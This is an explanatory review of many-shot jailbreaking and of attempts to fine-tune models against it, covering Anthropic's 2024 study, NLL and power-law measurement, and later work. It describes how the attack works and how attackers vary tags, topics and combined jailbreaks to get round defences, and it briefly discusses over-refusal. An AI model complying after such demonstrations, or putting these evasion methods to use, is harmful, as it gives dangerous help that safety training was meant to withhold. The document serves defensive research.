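# Safety Fine-Tuning Against Many-Shot Jailbreaks

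## What a many-shot jailbreak is and how resistance to it is measured

A many-shot jailbreak is a method of making a chat model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker writes a very long prompt made up mostly of demonstrations, or shots, which are question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant complies with a harmful request. The attacker's real question comes last. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) reported that a handful of demonstrations usually had no effect, while a few hundred could jailbreak models from several developers. Later models have the same problem. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that refuse a harmful request on its own but may answer it after a long run of demonstrations.

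Developers can train a model to resist many-shot jailbreaks, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Most of the disagreement is about the slope of one curve, which is easier to interpret after learning what the attack relies on.

### Long prompts and learning from examples

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, according to a University of New Mexico guide. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory". At the start of 2023, a window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper. The product pages for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which was released in September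 2026, list windows of 1,050,000 and one million tokens respectively. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. This growth made the attack practical, because a 4,000-token prompt has no room for hundreds of full answers.

Filling a long prompt with examples can change a model's behaviour because of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or behaviour from examples in the prompt. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) says this happens with "no training updates", meaning that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word. Anthropic describes the many-shot jailbreak as a special case of in-context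 learning. People rely on the same ability for translation, summaries, arithmetic and many tasks that no developer foresaw, so simply weakening it would be a poor defence.

### Role tags

A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of tokens, with role tags marking which text comes from the user, which from the assistant and which from the operator. As Ackerman and Panickssery explain, developers train the model to treat operator text as authoritative and to expect anything from users, including rudeness, errors and harmful requests. Text under the assistant tag is usually the model's own output, which training tries to improve. A prompt full of assistant turns that comply with harmful requests therefore looks like a record of the model's own past behavior.

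Most modern systems build the tags from special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as vocabulary entries reserved for structure. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that, as a safeguard, only the chat template, the software that lays out the conversation, can insert a genuine special token. If a user types something that looks like one, the system breaks it into ordinary text.

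An operator can enforce this rule on incoming text, which is called input sanitisation. An attacker then has to use imitation tags, which can still do harm. Edelman and colleagues found that models also infer who is speaking from style, content and tag-like text, even when the special tokens alone would identify the speaker.

### Training a model to refuse

Anthropic's glossary defines fine-tuning as further training of an already trained model on additional data. Safety fine-tuning uses this training to teach refusals in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

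Either method can use only ordinary conversations. Targeted fine-tuning also includes many-shot jailbreak prompts, each ending with a safe answer, which trains the model to refuse after a series of bad examples.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the more intuitive of the two measures in use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

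A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers then read 50 of the answers, all from Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Another attack placed twenty harmful demonstrations before the request, much like a small many-shot jailbreak. Its success rate on Vicuna was 40% by keyword matching, 44% by the language-model judge and 4% by a trained classifier.

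The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance per try reaches about 60% over ninety independent tries (1 − 0.99^90), even though the attack itself hasn't improved. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison of two success rates is sound when both rates accurately measure quantities worth comparing. A gap between the success rates in two papers can easily come from differences between their judges.

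Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 as their judge, gave it about a dozen labelled examples, and checked it against 2,000 answers labelled by hand. It was right about 98% of the time. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but a 2% error rate is large compared with the lowest success rates in the paper, the smallest of which above zero is 0.39%, or one answer in 256.

### Measuring attacks that still fail

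For this reason researchers also use the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Nobody has to wait for the model to misbehave. The researcher takes a harmful answer written in advance, places it after the prompt, and reads off the probability that the model gives to exactly that answer. In symbols, for a prompt with n demonstrations,

NLL = −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where each q and a is a question and answer in the prompt, q\* is the final question and a\* is the prepared harmful answer. The researcher then averages over many such prompts. A probability of one half gives an NLL of 0.7, a probability of 1% gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. Lower means the harmful answer is more likely.

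Suppose that extra demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is easy to see on a chart. A test with 256 questions would very probably record no successful attacks in either case, so someone looking only at success rates would conclude that the demonstrations had no effect. Measuring NLL also takes little compute, because one pass of the model over a long prompt gives the NLL of every answer in it, which is enough to plot the whole curve.

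Ackerman and Panickssery rightly call NLL a proxy, since it measures the likelihood of one particular wording. Training could make that wording less likely while the model still readily gives the same harmful content in other words, so a rise in NLL needs to be confirmed by the answers the model writes.

Anil and colleagues report the total NLL of an answer, which often runs into the hundreds, while Ackerman and Panickssery report the average per token, so the raw numbers from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so NLL adds up along the answer. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of one half, the total NLL is about 139, while the average per token is 0.7. The steepness of the curves is a fairer comparison, because if all answers had the same length, dividing by that length would shift the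 curve on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

### The curve and its slope

Anil and colleagues found that the average NLL of harmful answers falls with the number of demonstrations n along a power law:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the curve's starting height. With one demonstration, the first term equals C, so the NLL is C + K. Researchers call C the intercept because, when K = 0, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes and crosses n = 1 at C. A model with a high intercept is hard to break with few demonstrations.

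The exponent α, or slope, governs how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of the demonstrations multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). At α = 0.2 a doubling takes 13% off, at α = 0.1 it takes off 7%, and at α = 0 the attacker gains nothing from further demonstrations. (On the chart the line runs downhill, so papers that report its gradient give a negative number, and a gradient nearer zero is the safer one.)

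K is a floor. However many demonstrations the attacker adds, the NLL approaches K and never drops below it.

The formula is a fit to data. It gives no finite value for a prompt with no demonstrations, which Anil and colleagues fix with a slightly longer version. Arora and colleagues derive a different law by treating in-context learning as a form of Bayesian updating, and their law fits about as well.

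A hypothetical example shows what the two main parameters, C and α, do. If K is 0 and the jailbreak succeeds once the NLL falls to 5, the attacker needs n = (C/5)^(1/α) demonstrations.

| C (intercept) | α (slope) | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 12 | 0.2 | about 80 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.05 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 0 | no number is enough |

Raising C by a fifth costs the attacker some fifty extra demonstrations. Halving α costs nearly a thousand.

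This is not quite a fair comparison, because halving a parameter is a bigger change than increasing it by a fifth. Doubling C to 20, with α left at 0.2, also raises the requirement to 1,024. A higher intercept does protect a model, and the protection might be enough if the context window is short, but windows keep growing. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, about 49 harmful question-and-answer pairs filled a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 170 tokens per pair. At that rate, 1,024 demonstrations take up around 170,000 tokens, far more than any ordinary window held in early 2023 and about a sixth of a large one in 2026. Anil and colleagues add that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining demonstrations with another jailbreak.

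If α is above zero and K is below the threshold for a successful jailbreak, some finite number of demonstrations will jailbreak the model, whatever the value of C. Only a flat slope (α at zero) or a high floor (K above the threshold) protects a model at every prompt length. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether fine-tuning can flatten the slope or only raises the whole line.

### What a defence has to generalise to

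Even a perfectly flat line describes only the prompts the researchers tried. An attacker can change the prompt's length, topic, format or apparent harmfulness, and a defense that works against one of these changes may not work against the others.

Training on long prompts is expensive, so developers would like a model trained on short attacks to withstand long ones. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten demonstrations and tested with up to thirty. Results from the related field of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside material that a model reads, give reason for caution. *LongPIBench* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, reports that defences that had kept attack success near zero on short inputs let it reach 100% in most cases on long ones.

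Topic is harder to specify because the demonstrations and the final question in a many-shot prompt can have different topics. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations only about discrimination did not get a model to answer questions about deception, but a broad mix of demonstrations that excluded deception did. A model that has learned to refuse after demonstrations on the subjects in its training set may still comply after demonstrations on other subjects. To test for this, researchers hold back whole datasets from training, not just individual questions from a dataset used in training.

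A prompt's format is the way it marks its questions and answers. Input sanitisation forces an attacker to change the format, and there are many ways to label two speakers. A model fine-tuned to react only to suspicious arrangements of genuine role tags may miss an attack that uses imitation tags. A model that has learned something about the content should do better. Ackerman and Panickssery included both genuine and imitation tags in their training data for this reason.

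Long stretches of innocent text can also weaken refusals, according to 2025 work by Kim and colleagues and by Hadeliya and colleagues, cited in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). A model trained to recognize a series of harmful answers would find none in such text. Length itself may also reduce reliability somewhat. Anthropic warns users in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills.

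Defences are also tested on harmless prompts. A translator who pastes in two hundred sample sentences produces a prompt with the same format as a many-shot jailbreak, and the model should learn from all of them. If its training has made it treat any long run of examples as a threat, it may refuse the request or ignore the examples. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for refusing a harmless request that looks harmful. They measure it separately from lost in-context learning, because a model could still answer the translator without learning anything from the samples.

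## How harmful answers rose with the number of demonstrations

Researchers had already jailbroken models with a few demonstrations when Anil and colleagues scaled the attack up to hundreds. The models they tested are now long out of date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude 2.0, which they used for most of the tests, was retired in July 2025, and lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the current models. Newer models generally resist jailbreaks better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tried eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer ones. For many-shot prompts, Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of about 10% on GPT-4o, but 63.5% on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The 2024 figures from Anil and colleagues describe the problem as it was then, and they show how many kinds of variation a defence has to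 cover.

### The three test sets

The malicious use cases dataset contains about 10,000 questions that a developer would want a model to refuse. A model without safety training wrote them based on the usage policies of large AI companies, and the researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. The results cover violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Claude 2.0 itself classified each response as a refusal or a harmful answer.

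The malevolent personality set, from earlier work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, consists of yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. An answer counts as harmful if it fits the trait.

The insults set contains 568 harmless questions that people wrote while helping to train a chatbot. In the demonstrations, an assistant answers such questions with abuse. Claude 2.0 again judged, yes or no, whether a reply contained anything rude, mean or irreverent.

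An insult or a "yes" to a personality question shows that the model has copied a behaviour, but it gives the user nothing dangerous. The malicious use cases are closer to what developers worry about, and Anil and colleagues report those results only for Claude 2.0. The basic form of the attack also needed a programming interface, because apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a made-up dialogue history.

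### Harmful requests to Claude 2.0

The table gives the attack success rate for each category of malicious request, with the number of demonstrations along the top.

| Category | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 18.36% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
| Discrimination | 0.78% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 8.20% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
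| Illegal or regulated goods | 0% | 0% | 0.39% | 11.72% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |
| Violent or hateful | 0% | 0.39% | 0% | 3.91% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |

Each percentage is a share of 256 answers. Anil and colleagues used the same final questions at every prompt length, so the rise comes from the added demonstrations and not from easier questions.

Up to eight demonstrations, the rates of harmful answers are too low to distinguish from mistakes by the judge, but they then climb fast. Requests about illegal or regulated goods succeeded once in 256 tries at 16 demonstrations and 30 times at 32. Violent or hateful requests never succeeded at 16 demonstrations and succeeded 100 times at 205. Testing only up to 16 demonstrations would have made the model look nearly safe in both categories.

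The researchers saw no plateau in harmful answers, even with the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The trend is less clear for discrimination than for the other categories. Increasing the demonstrations from 128 to 205 produced only eight more harmful answers in the discrimination category, so the rate may have been levelling off, but it's hard to be sure with 256 questions and no error bars.

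The negative log-likelihood curves for the four categories had similar slopes, despite their very different subjects. Claude 2.0's safety training may have made it harder to get harmful answers to violent requests than to deceptive ones, but it did not make either category's curve noticeably flatter.

These NLLs were still in the hundreds at 64 demonstrations, when more than a third of the deception requests succeeded. Both can be true because the NLL measures only how likely one exact wording is. For long answers, how much the NLL falls is therefore more informative than its value.

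### Other behaviours and other models

Eliciting insults took far fewer demonstrations. About 8 pushed the rate of insulting replies past 50%, and 256 pushed it past 90%. On the personality questions, Claude 2.0 gave the harmful answer close to 100% of the time with more than 128 demonstrations in the prompt. The number of demonstrations needed to elicit harmful answers therefore depends heavily on the behaviour, and a defence that holds at 100 demonstrations for one behaviour may fail at 10 for another.

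To compare models from different developers, Anil and colleagues put the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 2 70B. They report that around 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five adopt the harmful behaviour. With enough demonstrations, each model's NLL also followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. Google's models are missing because Google did not let users read the probabilities needed to calculate the NLL.

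The weakness appeared in five models from four developers, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Anthropic's training. The test is much weaker evidence of how readily the other four models would have answered a dangerous request, because agreeing with a statement about one's personality is a far smaller step than writing harmful instructions.

### Changing the role tags

The researchers tested whether an attacker could evade a developer who looks for a long run of user and assistant tags inside one message. On the insults set, they tried swapping the two tags, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". All three changes moved the intercept substantially and left the slope about the same.

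The intercept moved in the attacker's favour. Anil and colleagues suggest that the altered prompts looked unlike anything in the model's safety training, so the training was less effective against them. If that is right, input sanitisation alone does not stop the attack, and it may lead attackers to formats that work better.

A further experiment tested how a model handles unfamiliar tags. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at user tags and at assistant tags over 1,000 ordinary conversations, and took the average difference as a direction separating the two roles. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activity at those words came to match the roles they stood for, which showed that the model inferred from the prompt who was speaking. This happened even when the conversation opened with an assistant message,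 which was unlike the model's training data and at first led it to confuse the two roles.

### Changing the topic

In the main tests, the demonstrations and the final question came from the same category. An attacker cannot always match them this way, because someone seeking dangerous technical knowledge may not know enough to write accurate demonstrations of it.

Demonstrations about discrimination alone failed on questions about deception, but a broad mix of other subjects worked about as well as a mix that included deception. Deception was a favourable case for the attacker, though. When the researchers left each of the four categories out of the demonstrations in turn, the attack became weaker on most of the omitted categories, but its success still rose steadily with the number of demonstrations.

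Anil and colleagues speculate that a long and diverse enough set of demonstrations could work as a "universal" jailbreak for any question. This remains a guess, because their evidence covers only four categories, all from the same kind of usage policy. The results do rule out the simple defence of looking for demonstrations on the same subject as the final question. They also show that testing one subject at a time can be misleading, since a model that still refuses after 200 demonstrations on one subject may answer after a mixture of subjects.

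### Adding a second jailbreak

Attackers can also apply another jailbreak to every question in the prompt. One technique, which exploits the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe, raised the success rate at every prompt length. Another adds a string of characters optimised by computer to make the model comply. It had a large effect with no demonstrations but a much smaller one in long prompts, possibly because the string works only at certain positions. Combining jailbreaks therefore does not always make an attack stronger, but testing a defence only against plain many-shot prompts leaves out the worst case.

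### Larger models

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and they had larger exponents, meaning that each doubling of the prompt helped the attacker more. This is worrying because the larger models could also do the most harm.

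The paper's appendix complicates this. Using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the researchers fitted a formula that covers prompt length and model size together. With the constants renamed, it is

NLL = A · (1 + n/a)^(−α) + B · (1 + N/b)^(−β)

where n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of parameters, and the remaining letters are constants to be fitted. The first term depends only on the demonstrations. The second depends only on the size of the model and takes the place of the floor K. Under this formula a larger model has a lower NLL throughout, but α is the same at every size, so extra demonstrations take the same amount off the NLL of a small model as of a large one.

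The formula fitted two ordinary benchmarks well: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It did not fit the psychopathy questions.

A lower floor can also make a model seem to learn faster. Suppose the first term starts at 10 and 32 demonstrations halve it. The total falls by a quarter, from 20 to 15, for a model with a floor of 10, but by half, from 10 to 5, for a model with a floor of zero. On a logarithmic chart, the second model's line is much steeper, even though both models have the same exponent. This could explain why large models seem to learn faster on the two ordinary benchmarks, but the same explanation can't be assumed for the psychopathy questions, where the formula failed.

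Whether larger models have a larger exponent therefore seems to depend on the task. According to Huang and colleagues, larger models can be easier to jailbreak by other methods because small models often fail to follow complicated attack instructions and so give answers that miss the point. A developer who has shown that a defence works on a small model therefore needs to test it again on a large one.

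### A second test on HarmBench

All these results come from test sets that the researchers built or chose themselves. A separate part of the team wrote its own code and repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. This replication used 200 harmful requests and the public version of Claude 2.0.

With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests. In HarmBench's published results for Claude 2.0, the best earlier method was PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and it succeeded on 2%. Human-written jailbreaks and direct requests had both failed on all 200 requests. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%. Choosing demonstrations from the same category as the request also raised it, mostly when there were few demonstrations.

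The 31% and 2% figures come from different judges. HarmBench used its own trained classifier, while Anil and colleagues used GPT-4 with HarmBench's instructions. On about 200,000 answers with HarmBench labels, the two judges agreed 91% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually because HarmBench labeled an answer harmful and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 therefore counted fewer attacks as successful, so the difference in judges probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.

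The rates for individual categories are less reliable. The team built its prompts from HarmBench's own requests, and the categories with the fewest distinct requests, which supplied the fewest demonstrations, also had the lowest success rates. The researchers therefore warn against reading a low rate as a sign that Claude 2.0 was robust in that category. The code and test set were new, but colleagues ran this check on the same model, so it was not an outside replication.

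### The same curve on harmless tasks

Finally, the researchers measured how ordinary in-context learning improves with more demonstrations, using six standard question sets unrelated to safety, including logic problems, trivia and common-sense reasoning. On all six, the NLL of the correct answer fell along a power law, as it had for harmful answers. In their announcement, Anil and colleagues say this "seems to be a general property of in-context learning".

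The resemblance supports the view that a many-shot jailbreak is a special case of in-context learning, but similar curves are only modest evidence that the same internal mechanism produces both. Different processes can produce a power law, and the rival formula from Arora and colleagues fits about as well. The two sets of curves also come from different models, because the researchers ran the harmless tasks on the base model behind Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, and most of the attacks on the finished product. Still, the base model learned from demonstrations in this way before Anthropic had trained it to refuse anything, so safety fine-tuning has to block one use of an ability the model already had.

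## Anthropic's attempt to train the weakness away

Anil and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks: supervised training and reinforcement learning, each with and without examples of the attack in the training data. All four raised the intercept, so prompts with only a few demonstrations became less likely to get harmful answers, but none noticeably reduced the slope. In their announcement, they say that training a model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed the jailbreak".

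### Ordinary safety training

The first experiments tested whether Anthropic's usual supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on conversations would eventually remove the weakness with more data and computing power. These experiments needed no examples of the attack. The researchers plotted the NLL curve at several points during training. If the weakness was fading, the later curves should have been flatter.

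The later curves were higher but about as steep. This was true of insults during supervised training, and of both insults and deception during reinforcement learning. (One caption in the paper has the intercept decreasing where the text has it increasing. The caption seems to refer to the probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the NLL rises.)

Success rates support this result without relying on NLL, which is an imperfect measure. The attack worked on a version of Claude 2.0 that had already been through Anthropic's safety training, so ordinary training had left the weakness in place.

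### The temperature check

Reinforcement learning can also raise the NLL for a reason unrelated to safety. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread, and at a low temperature the highest-scoring tokens get nearly all of it. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as lowering the temperature. If it does, almost any text that someone else wrote becomes less likely, whether harmful or not, so the NLL of a prepared harmful answer would rise even though the model still ranked the possible tokens in the same order.

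To test this explanation, Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's curve for insults at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. If overconfidence was the main cause of the high intercept, raising the temperature should have undone most of the increase. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept only a little compared with how much reinforcement learning had raised it.

Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least for insults, the only dataset checked. But changing the temperature can correct only a uniform change in confidence. If training had also made the model more likely to use different words or a different layout, the prepared answers would have become less likely in a way that no temperature could reverse.

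### Targeted supervised training

The researchers next trained a model on the attack itself. Training only on harmful demonstrations followed by refusals would have been simplest, but it might have taught the model to refuse after any long run of examples. To keep the model good at using long prompts, they varied everything in the training set except the kind of answer at the end.

The demonstrations paired harmless or harmful questions with benign or harmful answers, and the final question could also be harmless or harmful, which made eight combinations. The final answer was always benign, meaning a helpful reply to a harmless question or a safe reply to a harmful one. In one combination, an assistant gives safe replies to a series of harmful questions and then answers a harmless one normally. This trains the model not to keep refusing after the subject has changed.

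The benign answers came from two datasets Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless models. The harmful answers came from a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. The two kinds of answer therefore probably differed in style.

Training prompts contained between one and ten demonstrations. The researchers plotted the curves before training and at four later points, the first after about 134 million tokens and the last after about 1.07 billion. The slope remained largely unchanged between those two points despite the eightfold increase in training data, so the model probably did not just need more of the same data.

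For the tests, they used up to 30 demonstrations and four combinations, in which the final answer always followed the pattern of the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Final question | Final answer | Effect of adding demonstrations, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions, benign answers | Harmless | Benign | Almost none |
| Harmful questions, safe answers | Harmful | Safe | Almost none |
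| Harmless questions, harmful answers | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful answer still becomes more likely |
| Harmful questions, harmful answers | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful answer still becomes more likely |

The last row is the standard many-shot jailbreak. In both rows with harmful answers, training raised the start of the curve, but the curve still fell about as steeply as before.

Anil and colleagues add that training did not significantly change K, the floor of the curve. This is hard to establish with only 30 demonstrations, because curves with different floors can look nearly the same over that range. For example, a curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.06 and a curve with a floor of 200 and an exponent of about 0.22 can both fall from 310 at one demonstration to about 253 at 30, which is roughly the range on the paper's charts. The two curves are never more than 4 units apart over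 that range, but by 10,000 demonstrations the first has fallen to about 178 and the second to about 215.

The paper gives no error bars, so readers can't tell whether the data would distinguish two such curves. The experiment is good evidence that harmful answers were still becoming more likely at 30 demonstrations, but any claim about the same model at 300 or 3,000 is an extrapolation.

### Why only the benign curves went flat

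Before the targeted training, benign demonstrations in the prompt made benign answers more likely because they showed the model what sort of answer came next. According to Anil and colleagues, supervised training then taught the model the distribution of benign answers, so further examples in the prompt gave it no new information.

The model still responded to harmful demonstrations, so the flat curve does not mean that it had learned to ignore demonstrations. The training data could have encouraged this, because the final answer was benign whatever the earlier answers were like. Instead, the model seems to have learned what its answers normally look like while still using evidence from the prompt that the next one would be different.

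The way supervised training works may partly explain this. Every training example raised the probability of a benign answer, and none directly lowered the probability of a harmful one. Suppose that, after a series of harmful demonstrations, the model gives a safe answer 99.99% of the time. Eliminating the remaining 0.01% would reduce the training loss, which is itself an NLL, by only 0.0001, so the model has almost no incentive to improve further. The probability of a harmful answer could rise from one in a billion after one demonstration to one in ten thousand after ten with almost no effect on the loss, even though the NLL of harmful answers would fall steeply, from 20.7 to 9.2.

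### Targeted reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can in principle close this gap, because the model writes its own answers and training penalises the harmful ones. Anil and colleagues started from their usual mix of training prompts and replaced the part meant to teach harmlessness with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. They used a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. (They call it Claude Instant in their April 2024 preprint.) This model was still vulnerable to the attack, so it would sometimes write a harmful answer, which the scoring model would mark down.

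After 200 training steps, the result was much the same as with supervised training. The intercept for harmful answers had risen, but the slope had not changed. Using more attack prompts made no qualitative difference, even when they replaced half of the whole mix.

The ten-demonstration limit may have restricted what the model could learn, because training can penalise a harmful answer only if the model writes one. Once the model reliably refuses after ten demonstrations, it gets no more penalties, and training never includes the longer prompts that would still jailbreak it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with reinforcement learning in general. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what it would write after one.

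Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning also made the prepared benign answers less likely. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style had moved away from that of those answers, partly because the training mix still included general examples of helpful behaviour. A change of style can therefore raise an NLL curve without changing what the model refuses.

### Is a higher intercept enough?

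If training cannot change the slope, a developer might settle for a high enough intercept. Anil and colleagues accept that this might work for a model with a limited context window.

If α is 0.1 and there is no floor, raising C by 10% means the attacker needs 2.6 times as many demonstrations, and raising it by 50% means 58 times as many. A developer could in theory keep raising C until no successful attack fit in the context window.

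The researchers reply that adding a second jailbreak lowers the intercept again. By the same arithmetic, a second technique that reduced C by 10% would cut the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by 65%.

How much this matters depends on how far a second jailbreak lowers the intercept. Combined attacks on Claude 2.0 had mixed results, and the paper reports no such attacks on the models that had received targeted training. In their reply, the researchers identify a real way the protection could weaken, but they did not measure how much of it an attacker could remove.

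A high intercept is worth having in a product with a fixed context window if the developer tests the product with prompts that fill the window and with combined attacks. The developer would have to repeat those tests whenever the window grew or someone found a new jailbreak. Anil and colleagues call keeping the window short the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

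### Willingness or style?

The case against fine-tuning assumes that when the NLL of a harmful answer falls, the model is becoming more willing to comply. But the NLL of a prepared answer a\* has two parts:

NLL = −log P(comply) − log P(a\* | comply)

The first part depends on how likely the model is to comply, and the second on how likely it is to use this exact wording if it does. Only the first measures willingness, but demonstrations can lower both. Thirty answers by the same writer give a model plenty of information about the next one's length, layout and phrasing.

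Suppose training works perfectly and the model complies once in a million times, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The first part of the NLL stays at 13.8, but the demonstrations teach the model the writer's style and lower the second part from 280 to 240. The total falls from about 294 to 254. On a chart, the attack would seem to be getting more effective, even though the model is no more likely to comply.

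The wording probably accounts for much of the total. On deception requests, Claude 2.0's success rate rose from 0.39% with one demonstration to 73% with 205. The negative natural logs of those rates are 5.5 and 0.3, a difference of about 5. On the paper's charts, the NLL of answers to malicious requests is in the hundreds and falls by tens of units. The comparison is rough because an average of NLLs gives extra weight to questions that the model almost never answers, so the average for willingness could have fallen by more than 5.

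Studies of where safety training takes effect also suggest that most of an answer's NLL comes from its wording. Qi and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with and without safety training, token by token, on prepared harmful answers. The two versions of each model gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones to the rest. When the researchers forced a Llama 2 model without safety training to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Much of the decision to comply is therefore made in the opening words, but the NLL of a whole answer comes mostly from later tokens, on which safety training had little effect.

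*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that safety training changes the opening tokens and has little effect on later ones because a model without it already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one. Newer methods may affect later tokens more. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large difference from the original model throughout the response. Qi and colleagues did not test Claude 2.0, so it is uncertain how concentrated the effects of its training were in the opening tokens.

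Anthropic's results fit the idea that style played a part. Reinforcement learning made the prepared benign answers less likely, apparently because the model's style had changed. The same change could have made the prepared harmful answers less likely, in which case part of the higher intercept was not extra safety. In the supervised experiment, the model was trained to write benign answers but never harmful ones, so it could still learn the style of the harmful answers from the demonstrations. That alone could produce a flat benign curve and a falling harmful one.

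There is also good evidence that many-shot prompts make models more willing to comply, and that style is not the whole explanation. The attack worked even on yes-or-no personality questions, which leave almost no room for style, and success rates on malicious requests also rose.

The paper shows only NLL curves for the models that received targeted training, with no success rates, and those curves stop at 30 demonstrations. In their announcement, Anil and colleagues say that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" after fine-tuning, but they don't say how many demonstrations this took or how often it happened.

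A later experiment shows that the NLL can keep falling while a model still behaves safely. Ackerman and Panickssery tested a Llama model with no extra training, using prompts with imitation role tags. On one set of harmful questions, the NLL of harmful answers fell as demonstrations were added, yet after 48 demonstrations two language-model judges each rated 99% of the model's replies appropriate. The NLL curve fits two explanations. The model may have been learning only the style of the answers, or it may have been growing more willing to comply, but from such a low level that 48 demonstrations were not enough.

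Researchers could separate them by measuring the NLL of only the first few tokens, which determine whether the model helps or refuses. They could also write harmless demonstrations in the same style as the harmful ones and see how much of the fall in NLL remains. The most direct test is to sample the trained model's replies at each prompt length and count those that fulfil the harmful request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) distinguishes these from replies that merely contain no refusal.

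### What the researchers left open

Anil and colleagues write that fine-tuning might do better with "qualitative changes" to the training process, though they expect it to be hard to make such changes without damaging the model in other ways.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the original experiments, because the models, the data and many of the training details belong to Anthropic. They can try other training methods on open models, and in 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery reported one that did flatten the slope.

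## Why demonstrations can bring back behaviour that training suppressed

Anthropic's fine-tuning made harmful answers rarer in short prompts, but demonstrations could still bring them back. A simple explanation is that training changes how a model behaves before it sees any examples, but not how quickly it picks up a behaviour from them. Arora and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested it on Llama and on small models built for the purpose. Anil and colleagues and Chen and colleagues offer different explanations. The choice between these explanations matters in practice because they differ on what further training could achieve.

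### A law from Bayes' theorem

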